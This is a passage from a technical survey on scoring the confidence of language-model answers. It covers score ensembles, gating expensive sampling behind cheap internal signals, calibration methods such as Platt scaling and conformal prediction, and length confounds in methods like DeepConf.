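(The correlation is calculated separately among correct answers and among wrong answers.) Adding a useless score with equal weight is therefore worse than leaving it out. Equal weights also give too much total weight to related scores. For example, an average of perplexity, mean token entropy and an attention score puts two thirds of the weight on the final token distribution, because the first two scores are both computed from it.

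### How the uqlm ensemble combines scores

The uqlm toolkit, introduced in the opening section, includes a widely applicable version of this design. Bouchard and Chauhan use fixed formulas to convert every component to a confidence between 0 and 1, then take a weighted average with non-negative weights that sum to one. For example, semantic entropy (SE) over ten answers becomes $1 - \text{SE}/\log 10$, so an entropy of 0.50 becomes a confidence of 0.78.

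Component scores can all range from 0 to 1 and still vary by very different amounts. One component is the average cosine similarity $c$ between the answer and the other samples, which the toolkit converts to $(c+1)/2$. If $c$ is between 0.8 and 1 for nearly all answers, the converted score varies only from 0.9 to 1. With equal weights, it would have much less influence on the combined score than a minimum token probability that varies from 0.01 to 1.

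According to CVS Health's *Generalized Ensemble*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, the weights are equal by default. A user with labelled answers can tune two parts:

- **The weights.** A search library called Optuna tries different combinations and, by default, maximises AUROC.
- **The threshold.** A grid search by default maximises the F1 score, which balances precision and recall.

Tuning doesn't change the formulas for the components or their conversions. Bouchard and Chauhan also describe tuning the weights and threshold together. Either way, the tuned combination no longer counts as training-free, even if every component does. Its running time also depends on its components, so adding even one sampling-based score brings back the delay of sampling.

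Bouchard and Chauhan later tested the tuned ensemble on six question-answering datasets with four models, and it had a higher AUROC than the best single scorer in 18 of 24 cases. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) added code and long answers and compared four ways of combining scores. The best ensemble beat the best single scorer in 30 of 32 settings, and simple ensembles often needed only 100 to 200 labelled answers. They call their baseline optimistic because they picked the best single scorer on the test data, but they also picked the best of the four ensembles there. The gains were mostly modest, such as 0.88 against 0.86 for GPT-4o on code.

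The most relevant result for internal signals comes from Chauhan and colleagues' tests of ensembles with restricted model access. An ensemble of sampling-based scores beat its best component in 19 of 20 settings. An ensemble of six token-probability scores did so in only 11 of 20, probably because all six use the same token distributions. A new internal signal is therefore more likely to help if it adds information those distributions lack. Chauhan and colleagues tested only closed models, and they leave open whether an ensemble of internal signals could match sampling with less computation.

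They recommend logistic regression as the best all-round way to combine scores. Bouchard and Chauhan had earlier found that it performed worse than most of the individual scores it combined, so the choice is worth checking on local data. A weighted average is a sensible start with 100 labels. With several hundred, a more flexible model may do better. On the mathematics dataset OpenR1-Math, a random forest reached 0.90 for both Gemini models, while the weighted average levelled off at 0.80 to 0.86.

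Signals can also be combined without tuning any weights. CoCoA (unrelated to the decoding method of the same name in *Listen to the Layers*) does this with token probabilities and agreement between samples. It was never the best-performing method in these tests.

### Using a cheap score to decide when to sample

Gating keeps a compute-heavy score but computes it only for doubtful answers. The pipeline generates one answer, scores it with the internal signal, and accepts it if the uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise it samples more answers and computes semantic entropy. Setting the threshold at the 70th percentile of the signal's recent scores sends about 30% of questions to the sampling step.

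With the runtimes from the previous section, an answer with a RAUQ score takes 1.17 seconds. Semantic entropy takes 6.40 seconds, which includes 1.16 seconds for the first answer. The gated pipeline already has that answer, so the mean time is

$$1.17 + 0.30 \times (6.40 - 1.16) \approx 2.7 \text{ seconds}.$$

This is 57% less than running semantic entropy on every question, but the slowest requests are no faster. Seven in ten users wait just over a second and the other three still wait 6.4 seconds, so this doesn't help a service that promises a maximum response time.

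The gate also limits how many errors the pipeline can catch. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and 130 of those are among the 300 that the gate sends to the second score. The other 70 go straight to the user. A perfect second score would then catch only 65% of all errors, and one that catches 80% of the 130 would catch 52%. Well-learned misconceptions, which RAUQ often misses, are especially likely to reach the user without a second check.

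Sampling may not improve the decision. Semantic entropy had a lower mean AUROC than RAUQ in the comparison by Vazhentsev and colleagues, so a pipeline that discards the RAUQ score after the gate could be replacing a better score with a worse one. Combining the two scores for escalated answers requires no extra model runs. The builder also needs separate thresholds for accepted and escalated answers, because their final scores are on different scales.

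Before claiming that accuracy holds, the builder has to compute both scores for every question in a labelled test set, including those the gate would accept. The test should compare four policies that each withhold the same number of answers:

1. the cheap score alone
2. semantic entropy for every question
3. the gated pipeline
4. a pipeline that escalates a random 30% of questions

If the gated pipeline does no better than the low-compute score alone, the extra samples are wasted. The gate is not finding the questions where sampling helps if the pipeline does no better than random escalation. The builder should evaluate semantic entropy on the escalated answers, since a score that separates easy from hard questions overall may do much worse among questions that are all hard. If the pipeline also uses the extra samples to change its answer, for example by a vote, the builder should measure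 final accuracy too.

The test set has to be large enough to support the claim. If the gated pipeline and full semantic entropy make different decisions on 5% of 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for the difference in correct decisions is about ±1.4 percentage points. Even if both get the same number right, that interval is too wide to show that the loss is below one point. About 2,000 questions would be just enough.

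### Choosing among samples

Some pipelines already generate many answers to each question and take a majority vote. They can use an internal signal to choose which answers to count, and if the signal is informative early enough, they can stop generating the rest partway through. The signal only has to rank answers to the same question, so it doesn't need to be calibrated.

Chen and colleagues use the deep-thinking ratio in this way and call the method Think@n. It generates the first 50 tokens of 48 answers to a question, computes the ratio for each, and stops the 24 with the lowest ratios. It then finishes the other 24 and takes a vote among them. The stopped answers use only 1,200 tokens in total, and the layer readouts take little compute because they cover just the first 50 tokens of each answer.

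On AIME 2025, with GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort, Think@n answered 94.7% of problems correctly, compared with 92.7% for a vote over all 48 answers. It used 155,400 tokens per problem, while the vote used 307,600. The table shows percentage accuracy on all four benchmarks, averaged over ten trials. The self-certainty baseline also selects half the answers after 50 tokens.

| Model and method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
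|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, all 48 vote | 92.7 | 92.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, self-certainty | 87.3 | 91.3 | 78.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Think@n | 94.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, all 48 vote | 86.7 | 93.3 | 63.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, self-certainty | 86.7 | 90.0 | 63.3 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Think@n | 90.0 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 69.7 |

Think@n never did worse than the full vote, but the two tied on HMMT 2025 for GPT-OSS and on AIME 2024 for Qwen. On GPQA-Diamond with GPT-OSS, self-certainty did better than Think@n. For Qwen on AIME 2025, a vote over the shortest half of the answers also reached 90.0%, but saved only 8% of the tokens.

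The reduction in tokens is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. AIME has 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points, and the headline gain of two points is less than one problem. Ten trials on the same problems reduce sampling noise but do not show how the method would do on other problems. A second table by Chen and colleagues gives the full vote's accuracy on AIME 2025 as 90.0% instead of 92.7%, an unexplained difference larger than the headline gain.

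That second table compares different lengths for the opening passage. With 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 92.0% to 92.7%, no better than the full vote's 92.7%. It was higher only with 50 tokens (94.7%) and with the whole answer (94.0%). Chen and colleagues then used 50 tokens for all the main results, so the AIME 2025 figure comes from the same benchmark they used to choose that length.

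It is surprising that 50 tokens are enough. The ratios of Chen and colleagues' two sample answers differ by about five points, or two to three tokens in a passage of 50. If each token independently had a 16% probability of settling late, the ratio would have a standard deviation of about five points by chance alone. Many answers would also tie, since the ratio can only move in steps of two points.

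The main comparison does not include the natural control, a vote over 24 randomly chosen answers. This vote would use the same amount of compute as Think@n, and it might be nearly as accurate as the full vote, since the 25th to 48th votes seldom change a majority. A builder who already stores 48 answers per question can run this test without generating anything new, so it makes sense to do so before adding a logit lens to the serving system.

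Halving the tokens does not halve the waiting time, because the samples normally run in parallel. The user waits for the longest of the 24 remaining samples, plus a pause while the system scores the openings. Chen and colleagues found that keeping 25% or 75% of the answers worked worse than keeping half. All the candidates should come from one model at one reasoning level. The ratio falls as the reasoning level rises, so Think@n would tend to keep the weaker answers in a mixed pool.

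## Turning a score into a probability, a threshold or a guarantee

Choosing among answers to one question requires only a ranking. Telling a user that an answer is 80% likely to be correct, or promising that at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong, requires knowing how often answers with a given score are correct. Measuring this requires answers labelled as correct or incorrect, even if the signal itself needed no labels.

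### Why a good ranking is not a probability

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so their values can be meaningless as probabilities. In the worked RAUQ example, the answer with the drop in attention scored 0.768, or 1.768 in LM-Polygraph's code. The RAUQ score has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as the first token's probability approaches zero. CoE-C grows with the length of the hidden states, which varies between models.

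Mapping a score to the range from 0 to 1 does little to turn it into a probability. For a RAUQ score $s$, $e^{-s}$ still falls as an answer gets longer, even if the model is certain of every token. Vazhentsev and colleagues list better calibration in deployment as future work.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* distinguishes normalising a score from calibrating it. Quantile scaling, a form of normalisation, replaces a score with its percentile among stored answers and needs no labels. But if a model gets only 30% of questions right, answers at the 80th percentile of confidence may still be wrong half the time. Calibration uses graded answers to estimate output quality at each score.

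### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and binning

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. For an uncertainty score $s$, *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{As+B}},$$

where the fitting procedure picks the $A$ and $B$ that make the observed labels most probable. Suppose it finds $A = 4$ and $B = -3$ for RAUQ. The answer with the attention drop (0.768) then has a 48% probability of being correct, and the version without the drop (0.496) has 73%.

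Fitting two parameters takes few labels, but the curve must either rise throughout or fall throughout. If errors occur at both low and high values, as Sun and colleagues reported for layer-logit divergence, the fitted curve will be nearly flat. In a small set, every correct answer may also happen to score below every wrong one. The best-fitting slope is then infinite, and the curve assigns only probabilities of 0 and 1. A penalty on large slopes prevents this.

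Isotonic regression replaces the S-shaped curve with the best-fitting series of steps that never changes direction. For example, the five invented answers from the opening section, in order of increasing confidence (0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9), were wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The right answer at 0.6 and the wrong one at 0.7 are out of order, so the algorithm pools them and gives both a probability of 0.5. It gives 0 to the answer at 0.3 and 1 to the top two. The fit is perfectly calibrated on these five answers, but the probability of 1 is based on only two of them. A variant, centred isotonic regression, draws sloping lines between the steps, which preserves the ranking of answers within each step.

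Binning divides the score range into intervals and uses the share of correct answers in each as the probability. It is the only one of the three methods that can represent errors at both ends, but each bin needs enough answers. If eight of the ten answers in a bin are correct, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 44% to 97%. Noise of this size can give a more confident bin a lower probability than its neighbour, which changes the ranking.

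Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured how many labels each method needs. Their model, Laya, reads a text and assigns a probability to each option on a list. They grouped 1,065 questions by type and number of options, then counted the labels per group needed to bring the average ECE across groups below 65% of its original value.

| Method | Parameters | Labels per group | Typical failure |
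|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 10 | Needs logits for competing options |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 20 | The true relationship is not S-shaped |
| Binning | 1 per bin | 40 | Noisy bins, jumps at the edges |
| Isotonic regression | As many steps as the data suggest | 80 | Extreme probabilities from a few answers |

These minimums come from one small model and synthetic text labelled by an LLM, so a noisy internal signal may well need more. With 320 labels per group, Platt scaling had the lowest average ECE, at 0.046, while temperature scaling levelled off at 0.078.

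Khan and Misri also show why the fitted curve needs to be tested on separate data. Isotonic regression had an ECE of zero in every group on the answers used to fit it. They then split the data into five parts and tested each part with a curve fitted on the other four, and the average ECE rose to 0.108.

The best evidence on which method to choose comes from classifiers for tables and images rather than language models. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 2,000 experiments on such classifiers in *CalArena*. For yes-or-no outcomes, Platt scaling and two similar logistic methods had the best Brier scores on average. Binning did well on ECE but often made the predictions worse overall. Platt scaling also worked much better on log-odds than on probabilities, so a probability score such as P(True) should first be converted to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

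The choice matters less when labels are plentiful. In tests on LLMs that revise code, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that switching from Platt scaling to binning or isotonic regression changed the ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03. The score's initial calibration matters more. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applied isotonic regression to confidence that models stated in words, comparing it with their expected accuracy on each question. The ECE fell from 0.322 to 0.038 on one dataset but rose from an already low 0.014 to 0.019 on another.

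With one or two hundred labels, Platt scaling is the sensible default. Isotonic regression is worth trying with several hundred labels if a plot of accuracy against the score is clearly not S-shaped.

### Why temperature scaling does not fit an attention score

Temperature scaling divides a set of logits by a number $T$ before softmax. It works for P(True), which is computed from the logits of "True" and "False". If the logit of "True" is higher by 2, the probability is 0.88. With $T = 2.5$, the difference shrinks to 0.8 and the probability to 0.69.

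A RAUQ score is a single number with no competing options. Treating the score $s$ as a difference between two logits and computing $1/(1+e^{s/T})$ would never give an answer more than a 50% probability of being correct, whatever the temperature $T$, because the probability version of RAUQ is never negative. Platt scaling avoids this because its intercept $B$ lets the curve cross 50% at any score. Applying a temperature to the token logits before computing RAUQ would change the score, but it would still not be a probability.

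Even where temperature scaling applies, using one temperature for all questions can worsen calibration. Laya was overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 5 points on questions with three to five options. These errors partly cancelled over all questions, and the ECE was only 0.073. A single temperature raised it to 0.173 because the two groups needed opposite corrections. A separate temperature for each group lowered it to 0.039.

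Any single curve fitted on answers of mixed lengths will probably be too pessimistic about some lengths and too optimistic about others, because RAUQ penalises each extra token in a short answer. A builder can fit separate curves for short and long answers, or add the logarithm of the length as a second input to the logistic formula. Adding the second input requires fewer labels.

### Setting a threshold

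If the pipeline only accepts or rejects answers, it may not need probabilities. A curve that preserves the ranking also preserves which answers lie above a given cut-off. Khan and Misri looked for a cut-off that would keep errors at about 10%. With Laya's original confidences, a single cut-off accepted 6.9% of questions. Calibrating each group separately raised this to 46.3%. Setting a separate cut-off for each group, without changing the confidences, raised it to 45.4%, so most of the gain came from separating the groups.

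Probabilities are useful when costs vary. If a human review costs $2 and catches every error, and an undetected error costs $40, it is worth reviewing any answer whose probability of being wrong is above 2/40, or 5%. If the cost of an error later doubles, the cut-off drops to 2.5% and no new labels are needed.

Either way, the builder has to estimate the error rate among accepted answers. Suppose a threshold accepts 120 labelled answers and six of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11%. The upper limit is the true rate at which six or fewer errors would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is defined the same way for six or more. The builder therefore can't promise an error rate of 5% or less. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, the builder could have at most one error among the 120 accepted answers.

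Choosing the threshold on the same 120 answers makes the estimate too favourable, because the search tends to pick a threshold that had few errors by chance. For example, suppose ten scores all have a true error rate of 8%, and a builder tests each on a separate set of 120 accepted answers. The best of the ten will typically show an error rate of about 4%. The bias is smaller for neighbouring thresholds, because they share most of their answers, but the estimate is still too favourable.

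The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one half of the labelled answers and measure the error rate on the other. If labels are scarce, the builder can instead list thresholds in advance, from strictest to loosest, compute the upper limit on the error rate for each in that order, and stop when a limit exceeds the target. At the stated confidence, the last threshold that passed has an error rate no higher than the target, because the order did not depend on the results.

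### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set includes a correct answer. It needs a nonconformity score, which is high for answers that the method considers unreliable. With 200 labelled questions and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Compute the nonconformity score of the correct answer to each of the 200 questions.
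2. Sort the scores and take number $\lceil 201 \times 0.9\rceil = 181$, the 181st smallest.
3. For a new question, keep every candidate answer whose score is no higher than that value.

If the 181st score is 0.62 and the candidates are "Paris" at 0.10, "Lyon" at 0.55 and "Nice" at 0.80, the set contains "Paris" and "Lyon".

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 200, its correct answer is equally likely to have any of the 201 ranks. The probability that its rank is 181 or less is 181/201, or 90.05%. Using the 180th score would give 89.6%, just short of the target. The argument holds for any score, and a poor one only makes the sets larger.

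The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over questions. With any one set of 200, the true coverage will usually be between about 86% and 94%. Coverage can also differ widely between subjects. It could be 97.5% for history and only 60% for law, and still average 90% if four fifths of the questions were about history and the rest about law. If a set contains only one answer, that answer is not necessarily 90% likely to be correct. The guarantee no longer applies if users' questions start to differ from the calibration questions.

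Sampling also limits coverage, because no threshold can include a correct answer that is not among the candidates. The score for such a question is treated as infinite. If the correct answer is missing for 30 of the 200 questions, the 181st smallest score is infinite, and keeping every candidate would give only about 85% coverage.

### Conformal sets from layer-wise scores

Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, used an internal signal as the basis of the nonconformity score. They sample 10 to 50 answers to each question and use the logit lens to read the probability of each answer at every layer, once with the question in the prompt and once without it. At layer $\ell$, the score for an answer of $T$ tokens is

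$$I_\ell = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log p_\ell(y_t\mid \text{question}, y_{<t}) - \log p_\ell(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big].$$

If a layer gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20 with the question and 0.001 without it, $I_\ell$ is $\log 200 = 5.3$. The method sums $I_\ell$ over the layers and rescales the totals to range from 0 to 1 across the samples for each question. It then averages each sample's rescaled total with the share of samples that gave the same answer, and subtracts this average from 1 to get the nonconformity score.

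To test the method under domain shift, Wang, Kuang and colleagues calibrated it on one subject of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and tested it on another. They compared it with SConU-Pro, a conformal method that uses only the model's outputs. Averaged over five models, 11.9% of the new method's sets lacked a correct answer, compared with 14.4% for SConU-Pro, and its sets contained 1.80 answers on average, compared with 2.17. It did better on both measures for every model. The paper does not state the target error rate for this test, so it is unclear whether either method met it. Both would have missed a target of 10% and met one of 20%. The paper claims only better results under shift, not a guarantee.

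Without deliberate shift, the gains were less consistent. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the miss rate fell from 21.5% to 19.2% and the sets shrank from 2.30 to 1.98 answers. On CoQA the sets shrank by a similar amount, but the miss rate barely changed (22.3% and 22.6%).

The layers' contribution is unclear, since half of the score is agreement between samples and there is no test with the final layer alone. The rescaling also behaves oddly on multiple-choice questions, where each sample is one token and identical answers have identical layer-wise scores. Under the printed formula, if all 50 samples agree, the highest and lowest scores are equal, the rescaled value is 0, and the combined score is 0.5. If the samples split 60–40 and the majority answer has the higher layer-wise score, that answer gets $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$, which is higher than the score for a unanimous answer.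 The guarantee still holds, but the sets may be larger than necessary.

The method also requires many samples and two passes per sample. A tested threshold will be more useful to a builder who has one answer and a single-pass score.

### A pre-registered audit of three confidence signals

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, October 2026) compared three signals, using hypotheses and pass rules fixed in advance. The signals were confidence stated in words, a trained probe on the hidden states, and agreement among ten sampled answers. The study tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and three of mathematics problems. Each of the 30 pairs of model and question set had 500 questions, with 60% for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing.

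An early version of Ghosh and colleagues' code had a bug that could affect any extraction pipeline. The probe was supposed to read only the prompt, but the capture code stayed on during generation and also recorded answer tokens. They fixed the bug and added an automatic test. They also checked 200 grades by hand and found five mistakes, all correct mathematics answers that the grading program had marked wrong. Checking labels matters for calibration too, because a calibration curve fitted to wrong labels reproduces their errors.

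The audit compared the probe with a baseline that uses only the words of the question. Both predict whether the sampled answers will disagree. The baseline uses TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight. For factual questions, the probe usually became informative within the first few layers, but at the layer where it first did so, it failed to beat the baseline in 9 of 11 cases. The early signal may therefore reflect only the wording of the question, rather than early information about what the model does not know. At its best layer, the probe beat the baseline in all 24 valid cases, factual and mathematical, though picking the best of 21 layers on the same data favours the probe.

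The results contradicted Ghosh and colleagues' prediction that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated signal and stated confidence the worst. The table compares the calibrated signals on the 842 test questions for which all three were available.

| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Trained probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
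| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had about half the calibration error of sampling agreement, but also half the resolution and the worst Brier score. The Brier decomposition explains how this can happen. Put the answers into bins, and let $w_k$ be the share of answers in bin $k$, $f_k$ their average confidence, $o_k$ their accuracy and $\bar o$ the overall accuracy. Then, apart from small differences within bins,

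$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability is a calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far each bin's accuracy is from the average accuracy, so higher is better. The uncertainty term depends only on the questions. It is 0.202 here because the models answered 28% of them correctly.

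Giving every answer a 28% chance of being correct would produce perfect reliability, zero resolution and a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence came close to this, rarely varying far from the average. Sampling agreement had larger calibration errors but separated right from wrong answers much better.

A better curve could at most remove the reliability error, which would lower the Brier score by 0.008 for sampling agreement and by 0.002 for stated confidence. Berta and colleagues explain that no curve applied afterwards can add information that separates right answers from wrong ones. It therefore makes sense to choose a signal by its discrimination or Brier score and then calibrate it.

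The resolution figures are probably too high for all three signals. Ghosh and colleagues calibrated each combination of model and dataset separately, which added information about each dataset's difficulty to every signal. This is the main reason the rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 to 0.83 after calibration. The audit's internal signal was a trained probe, so its figures do not show how well RAUQ or a logit-lens score would perform.

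### When to recalibrate

A calibration curve or threshold applies to one combination of model, settings and questions. Five kinds of change call for a new check.

| Change | What it can alter |
|---|---|
| Model version | The scale of the score, the layers or heads that carry the signal, and accuracy |
| Quantisation | Every hidden state slightly, which matters most for answers near a threshold |
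| Prompt | The length and form of answers, and any rating the model gives itself |
| Decoding | Which tokens the model picks, and so their probabilities and the errors it makes |
| Subject matter | The share of correct answers and how well the score separates them |

A model's self-rated confidence can depend heavily on the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and as a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. When a model stated a confidence of 90 or more, it still chose to pass on the same question 27% of the time. A calibration curve fitted to one format is therefore unlikely to work for another.

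A fitted calibration curve is less accurate on new subject matter, even when everything else stays the same. When Khan and Misri fitted temperatures on six of their seven question sets and tested them on the seventh, ECE averaged 0.099 across the held-out sets, compared with 0.073 for random splits. On two of the seven sets, the correction raised the ECE. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) similarly warns that the quality of a calibrated confidence depends heavily on the size and diversity of the calibration set.

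If the new questions are harder but the scores of right answers and of wrong answers are each distributed as before, only $B$ in the Platt formula has to change. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60%, for example, lowers every answer's log-odds of being correct by 0.98, so an answer that used to have a 73% probability of being correct now has 50%. Estimating one number takes fewer labels than refitting the whole curve, but the builder still needs some labels to check that the score separates right from wrong answers as well as before.

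Tracking the share of answers above the threshold needs no labels and can reveal a sudden change. It cannot show that the error rate has stayed the same, so the builder also has to grade fresh samples from time to time. If the error rate is still 5%, ten or more errors will occur among 100 accepted answers only about 3% of the time, so ten errors is a reasonable trigger for an alarm. But if the rate has doubled to 10%, a sample of 100 will trigger the alarm only 55% of the time. Detecting a doubling quickly requires larger samples.

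## Checking that the signal adds information

A calibrated internal signal may still tell a builder nothing that a cheaper score would not. A high AUROC does not settle this. On many tasks wrong answers are longer than right ones, so a score that only tracks length can pass for a measure of confidence. The following procedure catches the common failures:

1. Choose a way to grade answers and check a sample of the grades by hand before computing any scores.
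2. Run the standard scores on the same answers: sequence probability, perplexity, mean token entropy, the number of tokens, and a baseline that reads only the question.
3. Measure what the signal adds once length is accounted for.
4. Compare right and wrong answers to the same question.
5. Keep every setting fixed and repeat the test on a new task and a new model.
6. Report an interval for each result, and for each difference between two scores.

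### How grading can reward a poor score

Many studies grade answers with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words, in order but not necessarily adjacent, that an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" shares one of its six words. Its precision is 1/6 and its recall is 1, so its F1 score is 0.29. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, this correct answer counts as wrong. Sequence probability falls with every extra token, so it will probably also rank the long answer below a plain "Paris", which raises the AUROC even though both answers are correct.

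Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight UQ methods with seven graders, four models and four question-answering datasets. The ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Answer length by itself was competitive when the grader compared words or text embeddings, but ranked last when a language model judged the answers. On 450 answers that people also graded, the language-model judges agreed best with the human grades.

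Random grading errors do much less harm. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and $b$ the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the score, the formula that Santilli and colleagues derive simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (a+b-1)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5).$$

With $a = b = 0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.70 is measured as 0.66, and one of 0.60 as 0.58. Every score's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of the scores stays the same. The ranking may change when the grader and the score both depend on length, because the error in AUROC then differs between scores.

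A language-model judge is therefore a better default than word overlap, but it should be a different model from the one that wrote the answers. A model grading its own answers might misjudge the same ones both when it grades them and when it produces a confidence score such as P(True).

Exact matching works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes two complications. First, responses that the grader can't match to an option count as wrong, and they tend to be long, which makes length look more informative than it is. Second, lucky guesses count as right, and no score computed from the model can identify them. Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of the four-option questions in GPQA-Diamond correctly. If it guesses at random whenever it does not know, 53% of its correct answers are luck and even a perfect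 signal could reach an AUROC of only 0.735, so the measured 0.605 for agreement between samples is less poor than it looks.

Length can also predict errors when the grading is sound. Althoubi graded eight open models by exact match and found that length predicted errors with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics and 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used a language-model judge and found that simple length statistics often matched more elaborate detectors. Santilli and colleagues had asked for a single brief sentence, which may be why length did so badly with their judge. Where length predicts errors, an internal signal has to improve on it, because length takes almost no computation to measure.

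### DeepConf and the audit of its windowed confidence

DeepConf is a method for choosing among reasoning traces. At each position it takes the 20 most probable tokens and computes

$$c_t = -\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\log p_t^{(j)}.$$

The confidence $c_t$ is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other 19 tokens then have very negative log-probabilities. DeepConf averages $c_t$ over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores the trace by its lowest window. It can drop low-scoring traces before a majority vote, or stop a trace as soon as a window falls below a threshold.

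*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested this score on 8,000 traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The model attempted 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 problems from GSM8K, 16 times each. Mallappa compared only traces for the same problem and excluded those that hit the token limit. That left 31 MATH500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems with both right and wrong answers.

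| AUROC | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter traces first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

On MATH500, length outperformed DeepConf by 0.130, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.257. On GSM8K the two were level. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa subtracted each problem's average from the score and from the logarithm of the length, fitted one slope to predict the adjusted score from the adjusted log length, and ranked the traces by their residuals. This ranking performed at chance on both benchmarks, with intervals from 0.372 to 0.607 on MATH500 and from 0.463 to 0.575 on GSM8K. The GSM8K result is firmer because its interval is narrower, but neither interval excludes a small remaining effect.

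The lowest window average falls as a trace grows because a longer trace has more windows. A trace of 2,048 tokens has one window, while a trace of 6,144 tokens has three that do not overlap. If the averages of those three windows are independent and normally distributed, the lowest will on average be 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, even if nothing is wrong with the trace.

This matters more when confidence changes slowly from token to token. If every token's confidence were independent, averaging 2,048 of them would divide the standard deviation by about 45, and the lowest of three windows would be expected to fall about 0.02 token-level standard deviations below the mean. In practice, neighbouring tokens tend to be high or low together over long stretches, so averaging removes much less of the variation. If the window averages kept half the token-level spread, the expected drop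 below the mean would be 0.42 token-level standard deviations.

Mallappa checked this explanation on single traces of at least 6,144 tokens. As the scored portion grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest window's confidence fell by 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Shuffling the tokens' confidences, which removes the drift but keeps the values, reduced the fall to 0.15. In random artificial sequences with the same mixture of slow and fast variation, the fall was 1.10 and 0.75, so drift alone is enough to produce the effect. Drift explains less on GSM8K, where 75% of the answered traces were shorter than one window and DeepConf's score was their mean confidence.

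The score was no more useful for deciding which traces to count or when to stop them. Voting among only the highest-scoring traces gave no consistent gain over voting among all of them. On MATH500, when both methods used half the tokens, generating fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy and the best early-stopping rule gave 88.4%.

The audit covers final-layer confidence in one small model. DeepConf's reported gains came from much larger models on harder problems, and some evidence suggests that its score holds up better in that setting. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested three larger reasoning models, including Gemma 4 31B, on four benchmarks. They sorted answers into ten bins by length and averaged the AUROC within bins. This lowered the AUROC of length from 0.686 to 0.524, as it should, but that of DeepConf only from 0.678 to 0.660. However, their bins compare answers to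 different questions. A score that tracks question difficulty could therefore do well on their test but not on Mallappa's, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

### Running the same test on an internal signal

Scores that use intermediate layers can depend on length in the same way. The minimum layer-logit divergence across windows would have DeepConf's problem if the divergence drifts. The formulas for the deep-thinking ratio and RAUQ depend on length, but a builder has to measure how much this affects each score. On one dataset in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the error rate rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of responses to 0.85 in the longest, but the scores tested showed no consistent dependence on length.

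A builder can control for length in three ways:

- Bins are the easiest to explain, but they have to be narrow. In *UMAS* (2026), a study of systems with several LLM agents, length still had an AUROC of 0.56 within quarters of the data.
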